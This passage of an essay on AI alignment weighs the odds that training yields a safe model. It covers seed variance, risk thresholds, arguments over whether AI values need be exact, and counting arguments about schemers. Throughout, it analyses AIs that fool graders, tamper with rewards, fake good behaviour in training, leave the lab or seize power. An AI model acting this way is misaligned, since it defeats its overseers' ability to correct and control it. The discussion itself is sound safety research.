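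Nearly all of these experiments repeat only the last stage of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the prompts that get past a model's refusals depend heavily on its particular pretraining run, so repeating only the later training does not give an independent sample of training outcomes. Pretraining a frontier model many times would be extremely expensive, and the results for smaller models are mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025), which used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, describes pretraining as largely stable, with some exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more similar late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Predictions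 converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones.

If this continues in larger models, seeds will matter less for frontier models in familiar situations. More of the remaining risk would come from failures that all runs share, which comparing seeds cannot detect, and from unusual situations, where runs may still differ.

A developer who hopes to overcome bad luck by retraining until a model passes a test also has to know how much of the variation between runs is real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a thousand fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller size and 2.24 for the larger. With the noise from the limited test set removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. For the smaller size, the seeds in the top 15% on one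 test were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds the same problem with a safety-related property, a proof that small changes to an image won't change its label. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost image dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. Retraining until a model passes can therefore select for a lucky test result as well as a better model.

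### How high the odds must be

Other industries set numerical limits on the chance of disaster. Under US and European aviation guidance, each type of failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, on average. Regulators based this figure on the accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million hours and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours, and they divided that allowance among an assumed hundred possible failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Four hundred reactors exactly at that benchmark would have one such accident every 25 years on average.

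A 95% chance of safety can't be compared directly with "one in a billion", because the first is per model and the second is per failure per flight hour. If all hundred failures were right at their limit, an airliner that flew for 100,000 hours would have about a 1% chance of being lost to one of them. People accept this because a crash kills hundreds rather than everyone, and because investigators can find the cause and fix it in the rest of the fleet. A 5% chance of failure per model is higher than even that lifetime figure, and if the failure is irreversible, there is no chance to fix other models afterward.

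Aviation regulators also require more than a low probability of failure. Under European rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. For software, whose faults are present in every copy, certifiers assess how rigorously engineers specified, developed and checked it instead of assigning a failure probability. Proponents of specified goals are asking for something similar, and a trained model is much more like software in this respect than like a part that wears out.

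How high the odds must be for a single model depends on which column of the table describes the developer's situation. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of an irreversible failure over the next hundred models is 1%. If failures are independent, each model can have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If either all hundred would fail or none would, the method can have a 1% chance of being bad, however many models she trains.

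"Most" would allow a 49% chance of failure, which is far too weak for such stakes, and people who are fairly optimistic about training agree. Bentham's Bulldog considers himself a rosy optimist, yet he calls a 2.6% risk, his own estimate, insane and wants the world to do much more about it. He is also less confident in alignment alone than that total suggests. His numbers imply that if people build superintelligent agents, there is a 9% chance that both ordinary training and better methods fail to align them. The rest of the reduction to 2.6% comes from his hopes that people will catch dangerous systems in time or that the systems won't be strong enough to win, which may be reasonable but aren't odds over training outcomes.

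Strict limits are also a problem for proponents. The developer who was 95% sure of reaching her goal could be only 85% confident that her model was safe. Nobody can honestly be 99.9999999% sure of an argument about a new technology, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than one in a billion. A limit that strict would in effect prohibit building powerful AI until the science had changed a great deal. Some people want that, but they have to defend it as a policy, since no safety argument of either kind could meet the limit today.

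Critics can answer that not building has risks too, so building should be compared with alternatives such as delay. If a year's delay means losing a year of benefits, such as cures that would have reached some patients in time, the delay is worthwhile when the reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss from an irreversible failure, exceeds those benefits. Someone who counts that loss as a thousand years of benefits should wait a year for any reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks mainly of people now alive might count it as fifty years, and would need a reduction of more than two percentage points. On either view, a year's delay would be worthwhile if developers learned enough in that time to cut the risk from 5% to 2%.

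The other alternative is that someone less careful goes first. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a rival's has 10%. If the careful developer's release would stop the rival from building, releasing is safer than waiting when the chance that the rival would otherwise go ahead is above 20%. But if the rival releases anyway and the failures are independent, the second release raises the total risk from 10% to 11.8%. The increase is smaller if both developers use similar methods that tend to fail together. The argument therefore depends on how the careful developer's release would affect the rival, not just on the risk from her own model.

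Every developer can also make this argument about the others. If ten developers each accept an independent 5% risk because somebody else would be worse, the total risk is the 40% from the table. The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody can stop the race, which Harms disputes. His institute's main hope is a global ban that would slow AI progress long enough for alignment research to catch up. Bentham's Bulldog counts the possibility of such a ban in his 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents. Harms thinks it is a mistake to fold that possibility into a single risk estimate, because people can still decide whether to stop.

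## The argument that an AI's values need not be exactly right

Critics of specified goals still owe positive evidence that training will probably produce a safe model. One attempt to provide it has three premises:

1. A model can be safe without caring only about one perfectly stated objective.
2. Ordinary training tends to produce models with several values, among them a strong concern for people.
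3. That concern persists as the model grows more capable.

If all three are true, the argument goes, most of the models that training might plausibly produce are good enough.

This reconstruction combines claims that Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made separately. Turner supplies most of the case for premise 1 in his 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He attacks the demand for an exact objective there, though he praises training stories and doesn't object to describing the model one wants. Pope mainly contributes a comparison with how people get their values, and he and Belrose have disputed arguments that dangerous models outnumber safe ones.

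Turner comes closest to a claim about odds when he discusses rewarding an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. He writes that this scheme is doomed only if every probable course of training would fail to produce values that include care for people, and it's not at all clear to him that every one would. But even if some would succeed, nearly all might still fail. Turner also agrees with an imagined critic who says that people need a tight story for why AI will go well.

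Premise 1 is only that some models with imperfect values are safe, which is weaker than the argument needs. To conclude that most plausible outcomes are good enough, the critics must also show that a strong concern for people makes a model safe, almost regardless of what else it values. That claim covers every model with such a concern, so the critics are relying on something very like a universal safety claim, with a loose training goal. Turner gives much better reasons for thinking that exact values are unnecessary than for thinking that concern for people is enough.

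### Why an exact objective may be unnecessary

Turner criticizes the two-step plan behind outer and inner alignment. He uses a strict version, taken from an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the AI must pursue the objective and nothing else. Turner calls the first step, finding the objective, "robust grading" because the objective must give high scores only to good plans, even when a very intelligent system is looking for bad plans that score well. Christiano told him that the objective doesn't have to be exact. In situations the AI can reach, it only has to match what people want closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ.

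Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes diamonds. She has a very smart person estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce, and she trains the AI to find plans with high estimates. If the training works perfectly, the AI cares about estimates. It will make diamonds as long as that is the best way it knows to get a high estimate. But unlike an AI that cared about diamonds, it will prefer a plan that tricks the person into giving an even higher estimate.

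Turner is 95% confident that an AI could fool any such grader. There are far too many possible plans to check, the AI is smarter than the grader, and real tasks have no precise definition of success. An AI that can act in the world could also alter the machine that produces the scores to make them higher. Penalizing the AI for tampering doesn't solve this if the AI cares about its long-run average score, since the high scores that follow would soon outweigh the penalty.

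Researchers have looked for robust objectives for human values, for making diamonds, and even for copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else, but they haven't found any. Since strawberries are much simpler than human values, Turner infers that the difficulty lies in robust grading itself, which he therefore thinks may be harder than the whole problem of alignment. But the same failures would occur if it were hard to get a powerful AI to do anything specific by any method. Turner accepts that we can't tell from these failures whether it is easy or hard to shape an AI's values through training.

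Turner's alternative is to treat the reward as a tool. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, but rewarding them leads to the behavior she does want. Turner compares the reward to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A developer could likewise use a reward that would have terrible results if maximized, as long as it gives the AI good values. She would still have to know which values she wants and how rewards shape them. Turner thinks the main unsolved problem is how to predict and control the values that a given series of rewards will produce.

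Turner and Hubinger are closer on this point than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Turner wrote an imaginary dialogue between the two of them, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his view. In it, a trainer watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The AI could fool her by putting a video screen over the glass, but if it has come to care about gold coins, it has no reason to. In the dialogue, Hubinger agrees, but adds that in practice the trainer would need more varied rewards to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception. Turner says he objects less to this version of the idea.

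### The comparison with people

Turner and Pope rely most on the evidence that people come to care about others without anyone writing down an exact objective. The brain's reward circuitry responds to things like sugar and pain and shapes what a person learns to want, but people don't generally live to maximize its signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends gives up all future reward. Turner's explanation is that past rewards led the soldier to care about his friends, and that he now acts directly on that concern.

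Maximizing the brain's reward signals would be a bad idea. Turner cites a 1986 journal article about a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain. She found it intensely pleasurable to stimulate herself with it, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to do so for whole days at a time. The human reward system is therefore not a safe objective to optimize, yet most people turn out reasonably kind.

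In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope explains why this might help with AI by comparing two ways to reproduce a painting. A photograph will copy the colors more exactly than a human painter can, but a painter working with brushes and paint will also roughly reproduce the texture and smell, even if nobody thought to mention them. Pope worries most about the parts of human values that nobody knows to specify. He thinks an AI is more likely to pick them up, at least approximately, if it forms its values by a process like the human one.

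The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a camera is much easier to use well than a brush and gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails here, because he thinks deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has no working alternative that could play the part of the camera. He also doubts that any method could align an AI with an arbitrary goal. If he is right, this is also a problem for proponents of specified goals, because many of the goals they might write down could not be achieved.

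Turner guesses that the human case provides about one bit of evidence against the two-step plan, which doubles the odds in favor of his approach. Someone who thought the two equally promising would go from 50% to about 67% confidence in his. That is a modest update, given how much of the critics' case depends on this argument. There are also several reasons to think the argument supports the claim that exactness is unnecessary much more than the claim that concern for people is enough.

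Most people care about others to some degree, but a few seem hardly to care at all. Societies survive this because a single callous person can rarely do much harm. But if training gave models the same range of characters as human adults, running many copies of one model would be like filling a city with copies of one person chosen at random.

Power also changes how people behave. Nearly everything we know about human kindness comes from people who needed others' cooperation and would have faced consequences for hurting them. Rulers without such limits have behaved much worse. Carlsmith points out that people don't share each other's values exactly and would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet aren't trying to kill everyone else. This shows that imperfect agreement is compatible with peace. But no one has ever been able to take over the world easily and safely, so we don't know how many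 people would decline the chance.

The critics' argument also depends on AI training resembling childhood in the right respects. Pope thinks it does, because brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next and then learn a smaller amount from reward. But the rewards may be very different. Evolution gave children social drives, such as a liking for company and approval, while an AI gets whatever rewards its developers choose. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a future AI that learns much as the brain does, and argues that if people can bring about a good future, AIs that are sufficiently like people can too. But those AIs would need prosocial motives, and how to write code that produces them is still unsolved.

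Turner argues that the human case is evidence for his approach, because we would be more likely to see it if his approach works than if only the two-step plan does. This is his answer to those who could object that reasoning from people is irrelevant to AI, since engineers didn't build airplanes with flapping wings. His answer seems right, but the evidence is about beings of roughly equal power who grew up among those they care about.

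### How much concern is enough

Turner defines a value as something that influences decisions in some range of situations. He expects an AI to have many values, as people do, and he doesn't think all of them have to match ours. An AI that strongly valued both protecting people and making paperclips would look for plans that did both. The same effort can also serve two values, as when someone who wants apples and bananas buys both in one trip to the store, so giving weight to one value doesn't take away an equal amount from the other.

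Turner concludes that total failure is easier to prevent than people thought, because the AI only has to care about people among other things. He also concludes that total success is harder to achieve, because an AI will probably come to value for their own sake some things that it first wanted as means to something else. A developer who wants an AI that cares only about diamonds is therefore unlikely to get one.

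But he adds that there are thresholds below which the AI doesn't care about us strongly enough and "we get no value". His example is a fear of spiders that affects his decisions only when he sees one. On reflection, he might find this fear silly, since spiders are interesting, and go to therapy to get rid of it. An AI could likewise get rid of a weak or narrow concern for people because of its other values.

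A small calculation shows why there might be such a threshold, and why it is hard to say where it is. Suppose an AI controls all available resources and divides them between people and paperclips. It gives people a weight w and paperclips a weight 1 − w, and x is the share that people receive. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to the AI, it maximizes

w × log(x) + (1 − w) × log(1 − x)

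and the best choice is x = w. If instead each additional unit is worth as much as the last, it maximizes

w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x)

and it gives everything to whichever has the larger weight.

| Weight on people | Their share if each doubling is worth the same | Their share if each unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 51% | 51% | 100% |

A weight of 1% might be plenty in the first case, if the resources include other solar systems and people get to keep the Earth, but even a weight of 49% is worthless in the second. So to predict what will happen, we need to know both how strong the AI's concern is and how its values respond as it gets more of what it wants. Turner makes the related point that a value has no single overall strength, because it can be strong in some situations and inactive in others.

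The AI's other values also matter, even those that have nothing to do with people. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, so that the AI has no need to pursue them by subversion. This could backfire if the AI also wants to disempower its developers, because it would then be free to concentrate on that.

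Critics therefore need a measure of "strong concern" that doesn't presuppose safety. Without one, their training goal is also trivial, and premise 2 just assumes that training usually goes well. Turner doesn't offer such a measure. He says his claim is vague because he hasn't yet sketched the kind of motivations he thinks would produce good outcomes.

### The situations a model actually meets

Another researcher, Daniel Ziegler, told Turner that he would like two guarantees: that developers can grade the AI correctly in every training situation it can understand, and that the AI will avoid catastrophic decisions in every situation it could face after training. Turner thinks both are more than we need. He argues that grading matters most in early and middle training, while the AI's values are still forming. Probably no human has ever met the second guarantee, and Turner suspects that even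 Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some situation.

He instead wants an AI that is kind to begin with and wants to stay kind. It would avoid situations in which it would behave badly, much as a recovering alcoholic may avoid bars. He would count the AI as safe because of how it behaves in the situations it actually encounters, even if somebody could describe a strange situation in which it would do something terrible.

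Turner also worries that insisting on good behavior in every situation could do harm. Suppose developers have an AI that cares about people, and they search for situations in which it would leave the lab without permission. They find one in which the AI wrongly believes that someone outside is dying and that asking permission would take too long. If they penalize it for leaving, they may teach it to care less about people who are dying. Turner calls this concern mostly theoretical, and he doesn't oppose such testing in general.

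Turner's point about actual situations is a good one, but it makes the critics' task only somewhat easier. The alcoholic knows what he has to avoid, whereas an AI may not know which situations would bring out its worst behavior. It also doesn't choose all of its situations, since users choose many of them and some users will try to make it misbehave. And the situations it meets will change as it becomes more capable and people trust it with more. A critic who relies on Turner's standard has to predict which situations the model will meet, including rare ones in which it could seize power and get away with it. Developers can't safely set up those rare situations as a test.

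### Strong optimization and small errors

The traditional reason for wanting exact values is that a powerful optimizer can turn a small error into a disaster. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish was close to what he wanted, but because it was fulfilled literally, he lost his food and his daughter.

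The effect of an error in an AI's objective depends on how many options the AI considers. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster that the objective wrongly scores above every good plan. An AI that examines ten random plans and picks the one with the highest score has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a disaster. If it examines ten million, the chance is over 99.99%. The objective is the same in both cases, so we can infer little from a weak system's good behavior about how a stronger system with the same error would behave.

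Turner replies that this is a problem for agents that maximize a fixed score. An AI that cares about diamonds doesn't look for plans that would fool it into expecting diamonds, because those plans don't produce any. If it can think about its own thinking, it will try to avoid them, just as a scientist choosing a project doesn't search for the most misleading grant proposal. Turner presents this as a tentative conjecture and says he doesn't yet know what happens in more complicated minds.

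The reply works for errors in the AI's judgment, which the AI itself would want to correct, but not for errors in what the AI cares about. Suppose an AI wants people to be happy, in a sense of "happy" that includes being permanently sedated. When it discovers sedation, it hasn't misjudged anything, and it has no reason to avoid it. It could pursue the plan ingeniously without maximizing any fixed score, so score-maximizers aren't the only AIs that can turn small errors into large ones. How much an error matters also depends on how hard the AI pushes towards the outcome and whether any of its other values count against it.

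Training also might not leave an AI with the looser kind of values that Turner describes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which, like the notes on social drives, is about a hypothetical brain-like AI, warns that continued training tends to make an AI's motives fit the reward too well. The AI then exploits mistakes in the reward, for example by kidnapping people and forcing them to give it positive feedback. In that case, training would produce the kind of agent that Turner wants to avoid. Turner thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could stop training from changing it, so rewards late in training wouldn't matter much. But this ability would protect bad values as well as good ones, and whether good values form first is a question for premises 2 and 3.

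### What counts as success

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, answers the objection in a different way. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he thinks that their argument rests on a more general one:

1. Current methods will produce AIs whose motives aren't exactly right.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that is practically worthless to people.
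3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI, they will get a worthless world.

Carlsmith is willing to grant that value is fragile in this way, so that an AI optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a roughly worthless result. But he thinks developers should be trying to build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, rather than AIs that they would be happy to see optimize that hard for their own long-term goals. Going rogue here means seeking power in ways that neither the designer nor the user intended.

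*What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines the outcome to avoid as a loss of control, where rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. It doesn't require complete alignment, methods that would still work for the most powerful AI physically possible, or a guarantee that people will stay in control forever. Earlier notes with the same title also express doubt that an AI has to care about what people would want after ideal reflection. An AI that answers questions honestly might be enough, as long as people can make other systems' actions depend on the answers.

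By this standard, exactly right values are neither necessary nor sufficient. A perfectly benevolent AI with long-term goals would have much the same reasons to take over as any other, since it could do more good with more power. Carlsmith would count a takeover as going rogue even if the future turned out well. The same is true of the AI that takes everything and sets aside 1% for people, who might live comfortably but would have lost control.

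So he looks for safety in what an AI is willing to do more than in what outcomes it wants. A person with a firm rule against lying won't lie now even to prevent herself from telling five lies later. An AI could be similarly unwilling to resist shutdown or escape from its developers' computers. Whether it goes rogue depends on how much it wants power, weighed against its unwillingness to do what is necessary to get it, its fear of failing, and its satisfaction with the alternatives. Developers can also take away opportunities to go rogue, so the AI's motives matter less.

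These motives can be imperfect. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is safe if the two agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or if it does something odd but harmless where they differ. He compares it to an image classifier that can recognize cats reliably in everyday use, although it makes mistakes no person would make on doctored pictures.

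Two remaining problems don't depend on how strange the AI's concepts are. The first is how much weight to give a rule. If the rule is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, but if it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the smallest chance of breaking it and be useless for anything else. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, so developers would have to find a balance.

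The second problem is that an AI with a goal may find a way around its rules. If it won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. How serious this is depends on how many routes to power the AI has. Suppose its scruples have a 99% chance of ruling out each route, independently of the others. With three routes, the chance that they rule out all of them is 97%. With a thousand, it is about 1 in 23,000. Imperfect scruples could therefore be adequate for an AI with few routes to power but nearly useless for one with many. This fits with Carlsmith's greater optimism about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make the next ones safe.

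If Carlsmith has the right standard, the critics need to change premise 2. Training would have to produce a reluctance to seize power that holds up in situations where the AI could succeed. It isn't enough for training to usually produce a strong concern for people, because an AI with that concern might seize power for their benefit. Carlsmith finds some hope in current systems, which often follow instructions sensibly in cases unlike their training. But he also says strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than we are.

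## Whether the odds can be estimated without a specified target

Critics of specified goals need at least a rough figure for the probability that training will produce a safe model. Proponents reply that critics can't get one without doing the very work they want to skip. The reply has three premises:

1. To estimate the odds, one needs a defined event.
2. One also needs a model of how training selects among the networks that could fit the data.
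3. Nobody can supply either of these without a mechanistic specification of the wanted model.

If all three are true, a critic who thinks most outcomes would be fine is either guessing or relying on a description she hasn't written down.

Asking for a defined event is fair, but critics can define one by outcomes. For example, "safe" could mean that in ten years of use the model never tries to seize power and never causes a disaster that kills more than a hundred people. This is the same as the trivial training goal, but it is the right event for estimating the probability that a model is safe. Similarly, a weather forecaster can estimate the chance of rain without describing how raindrops form.

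Defining the target still takes work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A description of the chatbot's inner workings would not solve either problem.

### Failure rates without a mechanism

Critics can also point out that with enough past cases, people can estimate a risk without modeling its causes, and they often do. A life insurer sets premiums from death records and doesn't need to know what any customer will die of. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and an engineer of the time could have learned that rate by counting collapses.

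People could learn how bad their bridges were by counting collapses, but they needed theory to build better ones. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theory of civil engineering with the later fall in the collapse rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Estimates from past cases also depend on future cases being similar. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly too confident, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record. With 95% confidence, one could claim only that the rate is below three per million. Even that claim could become false if other drivers got used to self-driving cars and started driving more aggressively around them.

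There are no past cases from which to estimate how often AI systems capable of taking over the world would try to do so. Records of weaker models' behavior help only if stronger models behave similarly and no model is scheming.

Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to fail without fully understanding it or counting failures of the whole system. They use a fault tree, which shows how failures of single parts could combine into a failure of the whole. If each of two sensors fails at most once in a thousand uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. The engineers don't need to know how either sensor works inside, but they must know how the parts are connected and that no shared cause makes them fail together.

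So the premise about selection is false as a general claim about estimates, but it is much more plausible when someone estimates the odds for a new kind of system before training it.

### Deriving the odds by counting goals

The best-known attempt to do that concerns scheming, and it argues that the odds are bad. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. An honest model will score well only if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or human happiness over the long run. It would collect coins anyway, so that its developers leave it alone until it can gain power. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument goes like this:

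1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. Schemers can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. Suppose Bob lives in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know what Bob likes, the ratio seems to give us some reason to expect him to choose Chinese food, but he may prefer Mexican. Training might likewise favor non-schemers as a class, however many kinds of schemer are possible.

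He also imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal that would score well, a ratio of about 10³⁰ to one. If each step of training can halve the set of goals still in play, a hundred steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. Proponents are therefore right that one can infer little from even a huge number of schemer goals without knowing what training selects for and how strongly.

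Carlsmith relies more on a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a further reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He estimates about a 25% chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer, if the model is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, and understands that it is in training. He bases this figure on personal judgment and doesn't calculate it from a count.

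### The same argument about overfitting

A network overfits when it memorizes its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope show that the strict argument's reasoning implies networks should nearly always overfit. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the pattern, because a network that overfits can answer new questions in any way, while one that learns the pattern has to give particular answers.

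One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from problems to answers, or about 1.1 × 10^430,100,828. The network was trained on only 992 problems, which leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions that get all 992 right, whatever they answer on the rest. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets even half of the remaining problems right. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly get most new problems wrong, but networks trained on this task do learn to solve them.

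Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to do well on the training examples and badly on others, and got networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet in the case that Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary training led to 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

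The comparison refutes the strict argument, which assumes that training is more likely to produce whatever is more numerous, but it only weakens the hazy one. Carlsmith replied that before anyone had tried training large networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. We now know that they don't overfit, so training is more likely to produce some kinds of network than their numbers alone would suggest. We still have to ask whether it is less likely to produce schemers, because a schemer that has learned to add also gets new sums right.

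### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possible outcomes when there is no reason to favor any of them. They argue that this works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often.

Sometimes the odds depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In a well-known paradox, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters. If every volume is equally likely, only one in eight has sides that short. We have no more reason to treat all lengths as equally likely than all volumes, and the two assumptions can't both be right.

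The estimated probability of scheming also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Equal shares for scheming and not scheming would give 50%. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score well, one of which is the schemer, so equal shares for the four would give 25% (though he didn't arrive at his own 25% this way). Equal shares for every individual goal would give almost 100%.

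Some philosophers would restrict the principle rather than abandon it. Michael Huemer would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Under his rule, one could spread probability evenly over possible goals if a model had a separate slot for its goal and that goal explained everything the model did. Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They think a network learns many habits, which people may or may not find useful to sum up as a goal. They add that a slot that could hold any goal would be wasteful, because the network would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have.

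Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI to have a goal slot, however. It only requires goals in the ordinary sense, as when people buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans as well as people do could have those. He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and we know nothing else about them, it is hard to avoid giving each about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. But nobody has shown that possible goals can be treated the same way, and the three answers above suggest that they can't.

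### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that counting functions (assignments of outputs to inputs) is a mistake. He says that a sound argument has to count programs or parameter settings (the possible values of all of a network's weights), and that he had meant this all along.

Many programs compute the same function. If programs are n bits long and a function needs only k of those bits, the rest can be anything, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs compute it. Suppose n is 100 and the data are points on a straight line. If the rule for the line takes 20 bits, 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. If each way of memorizing the points takes 90 bits, only 2¹⁰ programs implement each one. Even with a million ways to memorize the points, the programs for the line outnumber those that memorize by about 2⁵⁰ to one.

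So Hubinger's count favors simple functions and correctly predicts that networks will generalize. But it may also favor schemers. Suppose that it takes g bits to specify the goal an honest model needs, and s bits to specify the additional reasoning that a schemer does. If almost any goal would do for a schemer, its g goal bits can be anything, and

number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers = 2ᵍ⁻ˢ

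Carlsmith suggests that if a model already had 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to the right one would take about 50 bits. With g at 50, honest models are about a thousand times as common as schemers if scheming takes 60 bits, but about a thousand times rarer if it takes 40. Nobody can estimate the length of the reasoning scheming requires to within twenty bits in a network with a trillion weights.

Carlsmith compares how much performance each kind of model would give up, rather than using this count. At one bit per weight, pointing to a goal uses 50 weights out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. If a schemer needs ten more steps of reasoning, and the network can do at most about 10,000 steps in a row, the extra reasoning uses around 0.1% of those steps. He concludes that training would probably favor the non-schemer by this comparison, though he calls it a toy calculation.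 If those ten steps took only 40 bits to specify, the count over programs would favor the schemer instead, so the result depends on which method better describes training.

Belrose objected that Hubinger's version is really an argument about simplicity. It also seemed to rely on Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, and there is little reason to think training resembles it. Hubinger answered that he had used it only to show where the reasoning about overfitting goes wrong, and that one should use whatever assumption is closest to real training and still simple enough to reason about.

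Belrose would start from the probability distribution developers use to set a network's initial weights, and had never seen anyone argue for scheming on that basis. Hubinger likes that approach in principle, but finds it hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level facts. He says he would happily count over real parameter settings if anyone understood them well enough. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. People on both sides of the dispute therefore accept that nobody can currently do the calculation they would need.

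### Why good odds need evidence of their own

Belrose and Pope conclude that people should give spontaneous scheming a very low probability, "perhaps 0.1% or less". This doesn't follow from their criticism. Someone who rejects a bad argument for expecting scheming should return to the probability they would have given it without that argument. The 0.1% estimate has no basis if nobody has a good model of how training selects.

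Two properties of deep networks provide some evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, so it would be hard for them to carry out long chains of reasoning. They also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could misbehave without being caught.

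Both points are reasonable, but neither comes close to supporting the 0.1% figure. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a much longer chain of steps than fits in one pass through its layers. Developers also train models to refuse a request when a small change in wording makes it harmful, so networks can learn abrupt changes in behavior when training rewards them.

Even if the 0.1% figure were right, it would cover only one kind of failure. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares only about its reward could also fake good behavior, or try to escape human control to get more reward. A critic who wants a high probability of safety has to estimate the chance of these failures too.

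### The same problem for proponents

Critics can apply the same argument to proponents. To estimate P(G), the probability that training reaches their goal, proponents also need a model of how training selects, and they have no better one than the critics do. Carefully describing the AI they want doesn't help them estimate the chance of getting it, just as describing a lottery ticket doesn't help anyone estimate its chance of winning.

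This symmetry objection refutes the claim that a specified goal makes the odds calculable before training. Hubinger nearly concedes this when he criticizes rationales that rest on inductive bias alone. He answers that developers can look for a specified target during training, so they don't need to know the odds as precisely in advance.

Suppose a developer has no idea whether P(G) is 5% or 50%. She has a test that passes every model that meets G, and also some that don't. Here is how confident she can be in a model that passes:

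| P(G) before the test | Test also passes 1 in 10 other models | Test also passes 1 in 1,000 other models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

With the weaker test, her confidence still depends heavily on a number she doesn't know, but with the better test that number hardly matters. A critic who has defined "safe" only by outcomes can't run a similar test, since nobody can inspect a half-trained network and see that there will be no disaster in ten years.

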